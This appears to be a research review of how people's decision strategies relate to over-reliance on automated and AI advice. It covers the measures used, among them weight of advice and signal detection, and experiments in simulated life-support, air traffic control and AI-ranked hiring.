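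Pachur tested the idea with pairs of diamonds described by four or eight attributes, such as size, colour and clarity. The screen showed every value and importance weight, and participants had already memorised which symbols were good and which were bad. The classification used response times as well as choices. Someone using take-the-best should respond fastest when the most important attribute separates the diamonds, and more slowly the further down the list of attributes they have to go. Pachur assumed no such pattern for the compensatory rules.

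| | Participants | Take-the-best users, 4 attributes | Take-the-best users, 8 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 80 | 12.5% | 45% |
| Experiment 2 | 160 | 1.25% | 10% |

In both experiments, participants used take-the-best more when there were more attributes. In the second experiment, participants using the weighted additive strategy took about 4.5 seconds with four attributes and 13.3 seconds with eight, and the typical error rate of those using compensatory strategies rose from 8% to 29%. Forst and Glöckner's finding that people can weigh evidence quickly may therefore not hold for larger sets of cues, since their participants had only four experts' ratings to combine.

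The gap between 45% and 10% is a reason for caution about the method. Participants in the second experiment had breaks and more training, and they came from a different city, but the pairs of diamonds had also changed. Take-the-best contradicted the compensatory rules on all 120 pairs in the first experiment's eight-attribute condition, whereas in the second experiment it contradicted the weighted additive rule on only 18. The measured proportion of people who use take-the-best therefore depends partly on which pairs are tested. It also depends on which rules the model includes. Neither model included satisficing or elimination by aspects, so anyone who used those was classified under another rule or, in Pachur's model, possibly as a guesser.

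Pachur found that strategy use was fairly stable over the 120 trials, which gives some support for classifying people first and observing them with an AI afterwards. But the second task has to resemble the first, because doubling the number of attributes changed how people decided.

### Questionnaires

Questionnaires are quick, and they are meant to measure lasting habits, not just behaviour in one session. *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (Schwartz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) introduced the best known in this area, the Maximization Scale, to identify maximisers. People rate their agreement with 13 statements. Some are about high standards, such as never settling for second best. Others are about searching through alternatives, such as flicking through television channels while trying to watch one programme, or about difficulty deciding, such as finding it hard to shop for a friend.

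The scale has attracted a lot of criticism, some of it from researchers who then published a scale of their own:

- **Content.** *Are maximizers really unhappy* points out that if maximising means pursuing the best option, many of the items ask about something else. *The Short Maximization Inventory* (2018) gives the examples of fantasising about a different life and struggling to choose a rental video.
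- **Reliability.** The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others. Schwartz's scale had an alpha of about 0.71 in its original samples, near the lower limit for research use.
- **Structure.** Rim, Turner and colleagues (2011), in *Studies of the dimensionality, correlates, and meaning of measures of the maximizing*, tendency, found that the scale measures three separate things. Someone who scores 6 for standards, 4 for search and 2 for difficulty gets the same average as someone who scores 2, 4 and 6, yet the two have little in common.
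- **Satisficing.** A low score counts as satisficing, so the scale has no direct measure of it. Turner, Rim and colleagues (2012), in *The Maximization Inventory*, added one, alongside separate scales for search and difficulty.

In *An item response theory and factor analytic examination of two prominent maximizing tendency scales*, Weinhardt, Morse and colleagues (2012) removed six problematic items from the original scale and three from its main rival, the Maximization Tendency Scale. Different "maximisation" questionnaires may therefore not measure the same trait. More important here, none of the statements described above covers whether a strength can make up for a weakness.

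Dan Zakay's Compensatory Style Questionnaire (1990) is meant to fill that gap by measuring how inclined a person is to make trade-offs. An item of this kind has to present a conflict, such as a good salary but a long commute, and have the respondent judge whether one can compensate for the other. *Essays on Limited Attention in Information-Rich Environments* (Pande, 2020) reprints the questionnaire among the materials for an experiment on how consistently people follow decision rules they have been given. Zakay's questionnaire is the closest match to the distinction between compensatory and non-compensatory strategies, but far fewer researchers have used it than the maximisation scales, so there is much less evidence about how well it predicts real choices.

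The need for cognition scale measures how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published the first version in 1982 and a widely used 18-item version two years later. One item is about preferring complex problems to simple ones, and another, scored in reverse, is about not finding thinking fun. The items are internally consistent, with an alpha of around 0.9, though researchers disagree about whether the positively and negatively worded ones measure the same thing. The larger problem is that a high score doesn't show that a person weighs all the evidence, since someone who enjoys thinking may put that effort into choosing a single cue to trust.

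The Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire, which Leon Mann and colleagues published in 1997, measures how people cope with the stress of making decisions. Its 22 statements form four scales. Vigilance means considering the alternatives carefully, buck-passing means leaving decisions to others, procrastination means putting them off, and hypervigilance means deciding in a panic. Cronbach's alpha for the scales ranged from about 0.74 to 0.87 in the original study. The last three scales tend to correlate with one another, which makes it hard to attribute a result to any one of them. Buck-passing may not predict over-reliance on automated advice, even though the two seem related, because its items are about leaving decisions to other people, and someone who avoids responsibility may not hand it to a machine as they would to a person.

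All four instruments share the weakness of relying on self-report. The pilots who shut down an engine over a false fire message would have scored well on a questionnaire about careful checking.

### What counts as over-reliance

The most common measure of over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that people end up agreeing with. This is easy to collect, but it can be misleading because people also make mistakes on their own. Suppose a novice and an expert each receive 100 wrong recommendations on questions with two possible answers. They answer each question alone first, then see the advice and answer again.

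| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers | 40 | 10 |
| Right first answers changed to wrong | 5 | 20 |
| Final agreement with wrong advice | 45% | 30% |
| Right first answers given up | 8% (5 of 60) | 22% (20 of 90) |

The novice made 40 of their 45 errors before seeing the advice, whereas the advice caused two thirds of the expert's errors. A researcher who recorded only final agreement with the advice, and not first answers, would wrongly conclude that the novice was more over-reliant. The same mistake is possible in any comparison between strategies, because if users of one strategy are less accurate on their own, they will agree with more wrong advice even if they ignore it completely.

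In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's prediction in view. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 aided answers (7%), an expert who had been right the first time followed an incorrect AI prediction to the wrong side of the threshold. In another 29, a correct prediction led an expert to change a wrong first answer to a right one.

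That 7% probably understates susceptibility, since the 560 answers include those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in a quarter of them, the experts would have given way in at least 38 of 140 cases, or 27%. But some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency, because people who estimate the same image twice sometimes cross the threshold without any help, and no group repeated the task unaided. The count also ignores the size of the errors. There were 19 such changes out of 280 both with and without a ten-second countdown, but the changed estimates were on average 28 percentage points from the truth with it and 19 without it.

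### How far people move

For numerical estimates, *weight of advice* measures how far a person moves towards the advice. It is the final estimate minus the initial estimate, divided by the advice minus the initial estimate. Someone who starts at 40, sees advice of 80 and settles on 70 has moved 30 of the 40 points, a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

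The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and when the two are close, a small change can produce a large weight. Going from 79 to 82 after advice of 80 gives a weight of 3. Many researchers count weights below 0 as 0 and weights above 1 as 1. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always stays in that range, dividing the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. The 40-to-70 example still gives 0.75. But a person who distrusts the advice and retreats from 40 to 30 scores 0.17, as if they had moved slightly towards it.

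A high weight is not necessarily over-reliance, because the right weight depends on who is more accurate. If a pathologist's estimates are typically off by 10 points and the AI's by 5, and their errors are independent, the best weight for the AI is 10²/(10² + 5²) = 0.8. At 0.75, the person in the example would be relying on it slightly too little. Rosbach and colleagues found an average weight of 0.51 and compared it with two benchmarks from earlier work: equal weighting, which is roughly rational for good, independent advice, and the weight of about 0.3 that people typically give to advice from others. Calculating the weight separately for good and bad advice is more informative. The pathologists moved towards poor predictions as well as accurate ones, but less far.

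### Telling good advice from bad

Signal detection theory accounts for both accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. It measures sensitivity (*d′*) and the criterion (*c*), which is how much evidence someone demands before responding. Sensitivity is *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*) and the criterion is *c* = −0.5[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)], where *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate and *Z* is the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations.

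For two of the calculated users with the 90%-accurate aid and three cues of their own, rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit and rejecting right advice as a false alarm. The user who weighed everything by log-odds rejected 34.3% of wrong advice and 2.7% of right advice, which gives a sensitivity of 1.5 and a criterion of 1.2. The user who followed the majority of their own cues rejected 78.4% of wrong advice and 21.6% of right advice, which gives a sensitivity of 1.6 and a criterion of 0. The two are about equally good at spotting errors because they read the same cues, and they differ only in their willingness to overrule the aid. Counting only accepted wrong advice would make the second user look far better at spotting errors, even though that user was right less often overall.

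Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, applied these measures to the judgement itself rather than to the advice. Their 290 participants decided whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them with AI support designed to be right 70% of the time. The three versions of the support that included a recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with no AI, so people needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. A version that let people explore the evidence without a recommendation had no significant effect. Measuring only overall accuracy would have missed the change, because accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

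Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but it may not have done harm. The model's baseline criterion was a very strict 1.16, so lowering it by 0.34 moved people towards the neutral point of zero. A lower criterion is worse only where false alarms do more harm than misses, as in their example of a forensic analyst naming a suspect. Each person also completed only ten trials in each of the two phases, which makes individual estimates of *d′* and *c* rough. This matters much more when comparing individuals than when comparing large groups.

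The remaining measure is checking behaviour, which covers whether a person opened the information behind a recommendation, how much of it they opened, and whether they did so before committing to an answer. It separates the weak form of automation bias, in which the person never sees the contrary evidence, from the strong form, in which they see it but override it. It cannot replace the other measures, because a person may open a file and ignore it, and someone with a very accurate aid may be right not to open it. Using the number of opened cells both to identify "careful weighers" and to measure verification is also circular, because careful weighers will then verify more by definition.

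### A minimum design

To link strategy to over-reliance, a researcher has to classify people's strategies before showing them any advice, because advice distorts the classification. If an AI ranks applicants by a weighted sum, a recruiter who follows it blindly will make exactly the same choices as someone using a weighted additive strategy, and the model will misclassify the recruiter as weighing all the evidence.

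In the first part, people would therefore choose without advice between pairs of options on which the rules disagree, and the researcher would record their information search as a cross-check. The second part would use new items with the same number of attributes and the same layout. People would answer, see the AI's recommendation and answer again. Most recommendations would be right, and the researcher would choose beforehand which items get wrong ones.

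Wrong advice in those items should recommend a candidate whom none of the strategies would choose. In the original table, take-the-best chooses Anna, so if the AI wrongly recommended her, a take-the-best user would agree without having been influenced. If Ben's work sample score is raised from 7 to 10, he wins under the weighted additive rule, equal weights and take-the-best. If the AI then recommends Clara, a recruiter who switches from Ben to Clara does so because of the advice. The main result would be the share of right first answers that each group gives up after wrong advice, reported alongside the share of wrong first answers that each group corrects after right advice.

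Asking people for a first answer may make them less willing to change it, so some participants should see the advice immediately. A control group that answers the same items without advice would show how many errors people make anyway, as the unaided students did in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation.

Studies need many participants to find enough take-the-best users. If one person in seven uses the strategy, as among the loan officers, it takes about 350 participants to find 50. Tasks with eight attributes should produce more take-the-best users than tasks with four. Errors in labelling people's strategies also shrink the measured difference between groups. Suppose weighers give up 10% of their right answers and take-the-best users give up 30%, but a fifth of each labelled group belongs in the other. The researcher will then observe 14% and 26%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. Using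 the probability that each person follows each strategy, instead of a single label, would reduce this problem.

Even a clear difference in over-reliance between people who weigh all the evidence and people who rely on a single cue would not show that the strategy caused it, because the first group may also be more motivated or better at the task. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning people to practise one strategy or the other before the advice appears, provided they check that people keep using it.

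## Laboratory experiments on combining advice with one's own evidence

People sometimes open every reading that contradicts a machine's advice and then follow the advice anyway, so a thorough search doesn't always mean they weighed the evidence. In two Berlin experiments with a simulated life-support system, 16 of the 29 students who accepted a wrong automated diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it.

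### Opening the evidence without taking it in

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the students had to work out its cause and order the right repair. The screen hid each reading until they clicked on its tank, flow meter or graph, and then showed it for ten seconds. As with an information board, the researchers could therefore see which readings each student checked. Most faults took two to four readings to diagnose.

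After the training, 42 of the students worked with an aid that named the cause of each fault, and the other 14 worked without one. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 aided students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, while one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault.

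Seven of the 18 had not opened all the readings they needed, but the other 11 had. When the readings contradicted the aid, students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had looked at the readings without taking them in. The timing alone can't establish this, because noticing a contradiction would itself slow a person down.

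They tested the idea with 88 more students by stopping the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. The students then had to report which readings they had opened and what these had shown. Eleven had followed the aid, and their errors fall into three groups, which correspond to different accounts of strategy:

| What the student did | Students | Strategy account |
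|---|---|---|
| Did not open all the readings needed | 6 | Stopped searching early, as in take-the-best with the aid as the top cue |
| Opened them all but misreported what they showed | 4 | No standard strategy: the contrary evidence never entered the decision correctly |
| Opened them all, reported them correctly and still followed the aid | 1 | Weighed the evidence but gave the aid too much weight |

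The match with strategies is an inference, since Manzey and colleagues did not classify how the students made decisions. Only the first group searched too little, so anyone classifying the students from a log of their clicks would have counted the other five as thorough checkers.

Three of the four students who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much too low. They may have glanced at the reading without processing it, or reinterpreted it to fit the diagnosis, the kind of distortion that parallel constraint satisfaction predicts. Forgetting is less likely, because the questions came immediately and only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error had similar trouble.

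The readings unequivocally contradicted the aid, so students who followed it were making a mistake under any sensible weighting of the evidence. The user in the calculation, by contrast, had three 70% cues and good reason to follow most of the wrong advice. Requiring people to open every necessary reading could have prevented at most 13 of the 29 errors in the two experiments, and fewer if they had clicked through the extra readings without paying attention.

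### Less searching, and what a failure changes

Searching less was often harmless. As the first experiment went on, the aided students learned to open fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while they continued to open about 93.5% of the essential ones. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants had to pick out a particular ship. They took an average of 15.85 information-gathering steps with an aid and 20.01 without one, and they were more accurate with the aid. Even with the aid, though, those who took more steps tended to be more accurate (the correlation was about 0.4 or 0.3, depending on how much the aid explained).

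The effort-accuracy account predicts that people will skip the most laborious checks first, and the Berlin students did. They completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex, which required them to intervene in the system as well as read it. The students whose aid would also carry out the repair skipped the most interventions, but they were no more likely than the other aided students to follow the wrong diagnosis.

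Seeing the aid fail once made students much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis later. In the second experiment, half the students saw the aid fail at the start of the session. At the end, 2 of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen a failure. Among the students who worked through the longer session, those who saw the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. The students who saw the early failure slowly regained trust in the aid as it went on to give correct diagnoses, but they kept checking its diagnoses.

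A long run of correct diagnoses had less effect than expected from the learning account. Of the students who had not seen a failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones and 3 of 22 did so after 20, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, however, Schuler and Yang found that 41 participants who tracked a target while watching for threats relied more on an aid, and scored higher, as they gained experience over the session.

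The share of people who follow a first wrong diagnosis also varies a lot between experiments, so none of these figures is a general rate of automation bias. The share was 43% in the first Berlin experiment, 20% among the comparable students in the second, and from 21% to 75% in earlier experiments of the same kind that Manzey and colleagues cite.

### Advice in a race between two answers

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues collected 2,400 decisions from each of 24 people. This gives more information about how each person combines advice with evidence than one wrong diagnosis per person does. The participants watched two aircraft on crossing paths and had eight seconds to judge whether they would come too close to each other. The aircraft's speeds and positions were always on the screen.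 In half the trials, an aid that was right 90% of the time also displayed its answer beside each aircraft.

Participants were right 89% of the time without the aid. With the aid, they were right 94% of the time when its advice was correct and 73% of the time when it was wrong. This works out at about 92% overall, a small net gain.

Signal detection theory gives a benchmark for these figures. Someone who is right 89% of the time without the aid has a sensitivity of about 2.45. To maximise their accuracy, they should shift their criterion towards the aid's answer by the aid's log-odds divided by that sensitivity, or 2.20/2.45 = 0.90 standard deviations. They would then be right more often overall than the participants were, but less often when the aid was wrong.

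| | Right when the aid is right | Right when the aid is wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants without the aid | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Participants with the aid | 94% | 73% | 92% |
| Calculated best for accuracy | 98% | 63% | 95% |
| Calculated best for the bonus | 93% | 84% | 92% |

The last row takes account of the pay. A correct answer earned one point, wrongly rejecting the aid's advice cost one, and wrongly accepting it cost nine. Rejecting wrong advice was therefore worth ten points more than accepting it, while accepting right advice was worth only two points more than rejecting it. This reduces the effective odds in the aid's favour from 9 to 1.8 and the best shift to 0.24. (Participants knew that accepting wrong advice would cost them much more, but not the exact penalty.)

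So the same 73% is under-reliance if the goal is accuracy and over-reliance if the goal is the bonus.

Other signal detection experiments have found people using aids inefficiently. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes one explanation from earlier research, a "sluggish" strategy in which people move their criterion toward the aid's advice, but not far enough. This is a compensatory strategy that gives the aid too little weight.

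Strickland and colleagues also used response times to work out how the advice affected the decision. Their model has a counter for each answer. Evidence builds up in both counters, and the first to reach its threshold determines the response. Advice can speed up the counter for the recommended answer (excitation) or slow down the other counter (inhibition).

Suppose both thresholds are 10 units, and the evidence fills the correct counter at 5 units a second and the wrong one at 3. The person answers correctly after 2 seconds. If wrong advice inhibits the correct counter, slowing it to 4 units a second, the answer is still correct but takes 2.5 seconds. If the advice instead excites the wrong counter, speeding it up to 5.5, the person gives the wrong answer after about 1.8 seconds. Strong excitation could even trigger a response before the person has looked at the aircraft, whereas inhibition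 only holds back one answer, and some evidence still has to fill the other counter.

The participants mostly used inhibition. When they correctly rejected wrong advice, they took an average of 2.48 seconds, against 2.02 seconds on matched trials without an aid. Correct advice hardly changed their speed. Strickland and colleagues also tested a version of the model in which advice changes the thresholds, which is closer to a shift in criterion, but found no support for it. The signal detection calculation is therefore a benchmark for the participants' choices, not a description of how they made them.

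### When the aid is better than the person

An aid that was right 90% of the time was about as accurate as these participants were on their own. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, used the same kind of air traffic task to compare aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. People counted the 95% aid's recommendations directly as evidence for an answer, but they mainly treated the 75% aid's recommendations as advice, without counting them directly as evidence. They also trusted the 95% aid more, and it had larger effects on their choices and response times.

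Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, summarise the two studies as showing that people rely largely on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is more reliable than they are.

This need not be a change from weighing evidence to obeying a machine, because in the model the recommendation and the person's own evidence still add up in the same counters, and strong evidence can still outweigh the advice. The log-odds weights also give a better aid more influence. A person who is right 89% of the time alone, and who weighs everything perfectly for accuracy, would be right in about 78% of cases when the 75% aid is wrong but in only 51% when the 95% aid is wrong. Direct accumulation becomes over-reliance only if it gives the advice more influence than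 the aid's accuracy justifies.

### One source at a time

The counter model assumes that people combine advice and evidence within a single decision. In *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, Kneeland and Houpt (2021) tested this assumption. Participants had to judge the length of a bar quickly, with help from a reliable but imperfect aid. The study used systems factorial technology, a method that varies how easy each source is to read and compares the full distributions of response times.

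Imagine a participant who uses the aid on a random half of trials and the bar on the other half. On trials where they use the aid, they have yet to respond after 700 milliseconds in 20% of cases if the aid is clear and 40% if it is hard to read. When they use the bar, the figures are 30% and 60%. Mixing the two kinds of trial gives these shares of responses still to come:

| | Clear bar | Unclear bar |
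|---|---|---|
| Clear aid | 25% | 40% |
| Unclear aid | 35% | 50% |

Making the aid harder to read adds 10 percentage points whether the bar is clear or not. If the participant uses only one source each time, the increase is the same for clear and unclear bars at every moment in the distribution. If the participant reads both sources one after the other before deciding, the increase differs at some moments, even though the average delays still add together.

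Kneeland and Houpt found the first pattern in all conditions, including those with bonuses for good performance and early experience of the aid failing. Yet the participants' choices suggested that they used both the aid and the bar over the session. To explain this, Kneeland and Houpt propose that people may alternate, relying on the aid for some decisions and on their own evidence for others.

Someone who alternates between cues uses only one for each decision, but a statistical model of all their choices gives weight to both, so they appear to be weighing the cues together. To tell alternating from weighing, researchers need response times or records of what information the person looked at.

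Alternating at random is a poor strategy. A person who is right 80% of the time alone and follows a 90% aid on half of trials will be right 85% of the time, less often than by always following the aid. They will also agree with 60% of its wrong advice. But if they are right 98% of the time on easy items and 62% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each, they can judge the easy items themselves and follow the aid on the hard ones. They will then be right 94% of the time, which is better than the aid alone. A person can therefore use one source per decision and still rely on an aid well, provided they know when their own judgement is good enough.

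The air traffic results don't fit simple alternation, in which participants follow the aid blindly on some trials and ignore it on the rest. If they had done this, their 73% accuracy with wrong advice would mean that they followed the aid blindly on about 18% of trials. Their accuracy with correct advice would then have been about 91%, but it was 94%. Their correct answers against wrong advice should also have taken about as long as unaided answers, since they would have ignored the aid on those trials, but they took nearly half a second longer. People may combine sources in one task and alternate in another. Judging a bar at speed leaves less time to combine sources than judging two aircraft over several seconds.

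### Misjudging how good the aid is

People can give advice the right weight only if they know how reliable it is. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 36 students sort shapes into circles and ellipses in three sessions: alone, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, and with one that was right 50% of the time. Each aid had a different avatar. With two possible answers, the 50% aid was no better than guessing, but the students responded more slowly with it than without any aid, so they apparently could not ignore it completely.

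Correct advice from the aids generally did not change the students' processing efficiency. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomly mixed aids of different reliability within a session. Performance then depended less on the aid's overall reliability and more on whether the particular suggestion was right. Adapting to an aid's reliability seems to be harder when the aid keeps changing.

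Zhang and colleagues also review evidence that people tend to underestimate imperfect aids. They cite Wiegmann and colleagues' work on diagnostic aids for the idea that people expect automation to be perfect, so they give its errors disproportionate weight and become less willing to rely on it. They also describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which an aid was right 75% of the time, but people were told that it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Those told 60% or 75% underestimated the aid, while those told 90% estimated its reliability more accurately.

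People who carefully weigh all the evidence can reject good advice if they underestimate the aid's accuracy. Someone with two cues of their own, each right 70% of the time, should never overrule an aid that is right 90% of the time. But if they think the aid is right only 75% of the time, they will overrule it whenever both cues oppose it.

### Differences between people

Participants in the same experiment differed a good deal in how much they relied on advice. In the first air traffic study, people whose accuracy rose more when the advice was right also tended to lose more when it was wrong, with a correlation of 0.79. This would happen if people differed mainly in how much weight they gave the aid. But Strickland and colleagues found that stronger inhibition went with larger gains from right advice, and stronger excitation with larger losses from wrong advice. Two people who give the aid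 the same weight on average could therefore differ in how well they resist its errors.

In the later study, people who used the aid's advice more as a direct input to their decisions also trusted it more. The earlier study found no significant link between trust and the effects of advice on performance, though its sample of 24 people was too small to rule one out. Trust in a particular aid is not a general decision style. A person may trust this aid because it has been right so often, and trust the next one much less.

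Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people are more prone to automation bias than others, because almost all their students neglected some checks but only a minority followed the wrong diagnosis. Their design gives little support for this. If every student in the first experiment had the same 43% chance of making the error, about 18 of the 42 would still have made it. An experiment would need to give each person several wrong recommendations to show that people differ, and use more than one kind of task to show that the difference is a habit.

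Excluding participants can also hide the differences. Zhang and colleagues excluded four of their 36 students because they were right less than half the time on difficult items when the 82% aid was wrong, which the researchers took as a sign that these students were not actively engaged in the task. That may be true, but people who relied heavily on the aid would also do poorly on these items, so those four could be the most informative participants for a study of decision style.

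None of these experiments classified people's strategies beforehand, so they cannot show whether people who habitually weigh all the evidence resist wrong advice better than people who decide on one cue. The air traffic method would give such a study a good outcome measure because each participant received 120 wrong recommendations, enough to estimate how strongly advice affects that individual. In the first Berlin experiment, by contrast, each student could make only one commission error.

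## Records of what people look up beside an AI ranking

Researchers at the University of Graz came closest to testing whether people who consider all the evidence make better use of a machine's ranking. They recorded every click while people chose job applicants from a list that an AI had supposedly ranked, and treated an even search across the applicants as a sign of a compensatory strategy. People who searched more evenly chose somewhat better applicants. But the ranking was on the screen throughout, so it may have influenced the searches from which the researchers inferred people's strategies.

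### The Graz dashboard

Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2024), in *The application of AI in digital HRM*, asked 93 people to imagine themselves as recruiters. Ninety per cent were full-time students, mostly of psychology. For each post, participants had up to ten minutes to choose and rank the best five of ten applicants. The first post was head of a marketing department, and the second was branch manager of a psychosocial facility.

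The dashboard opened with an overview that listed the applicants by rank, with a rating of each one's fit and a few keywords from their CV. Clicking on an applicant opened pages about their education, abilities and personality, with charts comparing these to the job's requirements. From there, participants could also open a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

The researchers wrote the ranking themselves, without an AI, and planted three errors for each post. Two applicants were ranked too high despite lacking an essential requirement, and one was ranked too low because the dashboard had failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' pages. Selection quality was the share of a participant's choices that were suitable, so one unsuitable applicant among the five chosen gave a score of 0.8.

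Malin and colleagues made three main predictions. They expected people to concentrate on some applicants rather than study all of them equally, those who searched more evenly to choose better, and this advantage to come from looking up more information. Earlier research on information search links how evenly people search to their decision strategy. People who let an applicant's strengths offset weaknesses need the same information about every applicant, while people who make no trade-offs can favour or drop an applicant early and leave the remaining information unread.

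### Where the clicks went

The researchers noted which of the ten applicants each of the 93 participants looked up most often. The top-ranked applicant was looked up most by 36 participants for the marketing post and by 20 for the facility post. If attention had been spread equally, each applicant would have been looked up most by about nine participants. Applicants in the last three places got less attention than those in the middle.

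Malin and colleagues call this status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place, and take it as a sign of over-reliance. The measure does not justify that conclusion, because a person who looked up the top applicant three times and everyone else twice counts the same as someone who looked up only the top applicant. The top applicant may also have deserved a closer look, since the ranking was wrong about only three of the ten. Some people may have used the first name on the list to learn how the dashboard worked, which would help explain the fall from 36 to 20.

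The two tasks produced 186 records of search. In 31 of them (17%), the participant chose from the overview without opening any applicant's pages. Thirteen people did this for both posts and five for the marketing post only, and none of them made an error-free selection. In the other 155 records, from 80 people, search ranged from uneven to even. Malin and colleagues describe even and uneven search as separate strategies, but they don't report a dividing line between them, a count for either, or the average selection quality for any of the three groups.

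Instead, they ran a regression on the 155 records. They measured unevenness as the standard deviation of a person's views across the applicants, and selection quality fell by 1.04 for each unit of it (standard error 0.35). The size of the coefficients suggests that the unit is a share of the person's views, not a raw count. If so, someone who divides their views equally among all ten applicants scores 0, and someone who divides them equally among five and ignores the other five scores 0.1. The second person's selection quality would then be about 0.10 lower, which is one more unsuitable applicant for every two posts filled.

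The regression explained 11% of the variation in selection quality, including the contribution of gender, instructions and how the dashboard displayed its ratings. It also seems to treat two records from the same person as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

The amount of searching accounted for a little over a quarter of the link. Each 0.1 of unevenness went with about 28 fewer views of applicants' pages. When the researchers adjusted for the number of views, the coefficient shrank from −1.04 to −0.74, a difference of −0.295 (95% confidence interval −0.618 to −0.076). The number of chatbot transcripts people opened explained none of the link (0.043, interval −0.148 to 0.300), which is unsurprising because the transcripts couldn't reveal the planted errors.

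Malin and colleagues interpret this to mean that searching evenly leads people to search more, which leads to better choices. But the unevenness score also depends arithmetically on how much people search. Someone who opens only two pages can't score below 0.2, and a score of 0 requires at least ten pages. A participant who makes little effort will therefore look uneven whatever strategy they use.

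### Even search without weighing

Some strategies that make no trade-offs also leave an even record. In the example with Clara, Ben and Anna, take-the-best and elimination by aspects would both count as perfectly even, and only satisficing would count as uneven. A participant in Graz who opened only the ten education pages would have looked perfectly compensatory while deciding on a single cue. That person would probably also have noticed the academic title that the dashboard had missed.

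People who weigh the evidence carefully can also leave uneven records. Suppose one recruiter looks up all ten applicants once, then looks up four borderline ones three more times each. Another looks up the AI's top seven once each and skips the last three. Their unevenness scores are almost the same, 0.067 and 0.065, but only the first recruiter could discover a good applicant near the bottom of the ranking.

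A person can weigh several attributes without opening anything. Half the participants saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality in the overview. They could have multiplied each rating by a weight, added up the results and picked the top five. This would have been a compensatory strategy, but it would have involved no verification, because every number came from the supposed AI. The log also recorded the order of the views, which could have been used to calculate a search index, but that would not have established which strategy a person used either.

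### Warnings, responsibility and summary scores

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, almost certainly report on the same participants as the 2024 paper. Both papers describe 93 people with an average age of 23 (SD 3.89), of whom 68% were female and ten had some experience of personnel work. The posts, the dashboard and the planted errors also match. The 2024 paper doesn't mention the overlap, but the two papers should count as one body of data. Malin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in human resource management*, an overview of a doctoral thesis, lists no later experiment of this kind. It describes the sample as "93 HR decision-makers", although most of them were students.

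Kupfer and colleagues studied how much people checked, not how evenly. Participants who opened more of the detailed pages about education, abilities and personality tended to choose more suitable applicants, with a correlation of 0.49 for the marketing post and 0.34 for the facility post. The correlations for time spent on those pages were 0.43 and 0.28. Use of the chatbot transcripts correlated less strongly with good choices, between 0.12 and 0.23.

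The researchers also randomly varied the written instructions. Everyone learned how the dashboard worked. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. Another read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and required them to verify the ratings, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

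| Average per person | Basic instructions (28 people) | Warning about errors (33) | Responsibility (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, marketing | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, facility | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Transcripts opened, marketing | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Transcripts opened, facility | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Suitable applicants out of 5, marketing | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
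| Suitable applicants out of 5, facility | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

Participants who were warned opened significantly more detailed pages for the marketing post and significantly more transcripts for the facility post. But in the marketing task, they spent less time on the applicants' main pages than the group with basic instructions (121 seconds against 234). Stressing responsibility had no significant effect on checking, and neither instruction significantly improved the selections. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that taking part in an experiment may have made all participants feel responsible.

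Warned participants rated their own decisions higher than unwarned participants did, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. But two of the four questions asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the ratings without checking them, so the higher score may partly reflect the extra checking.

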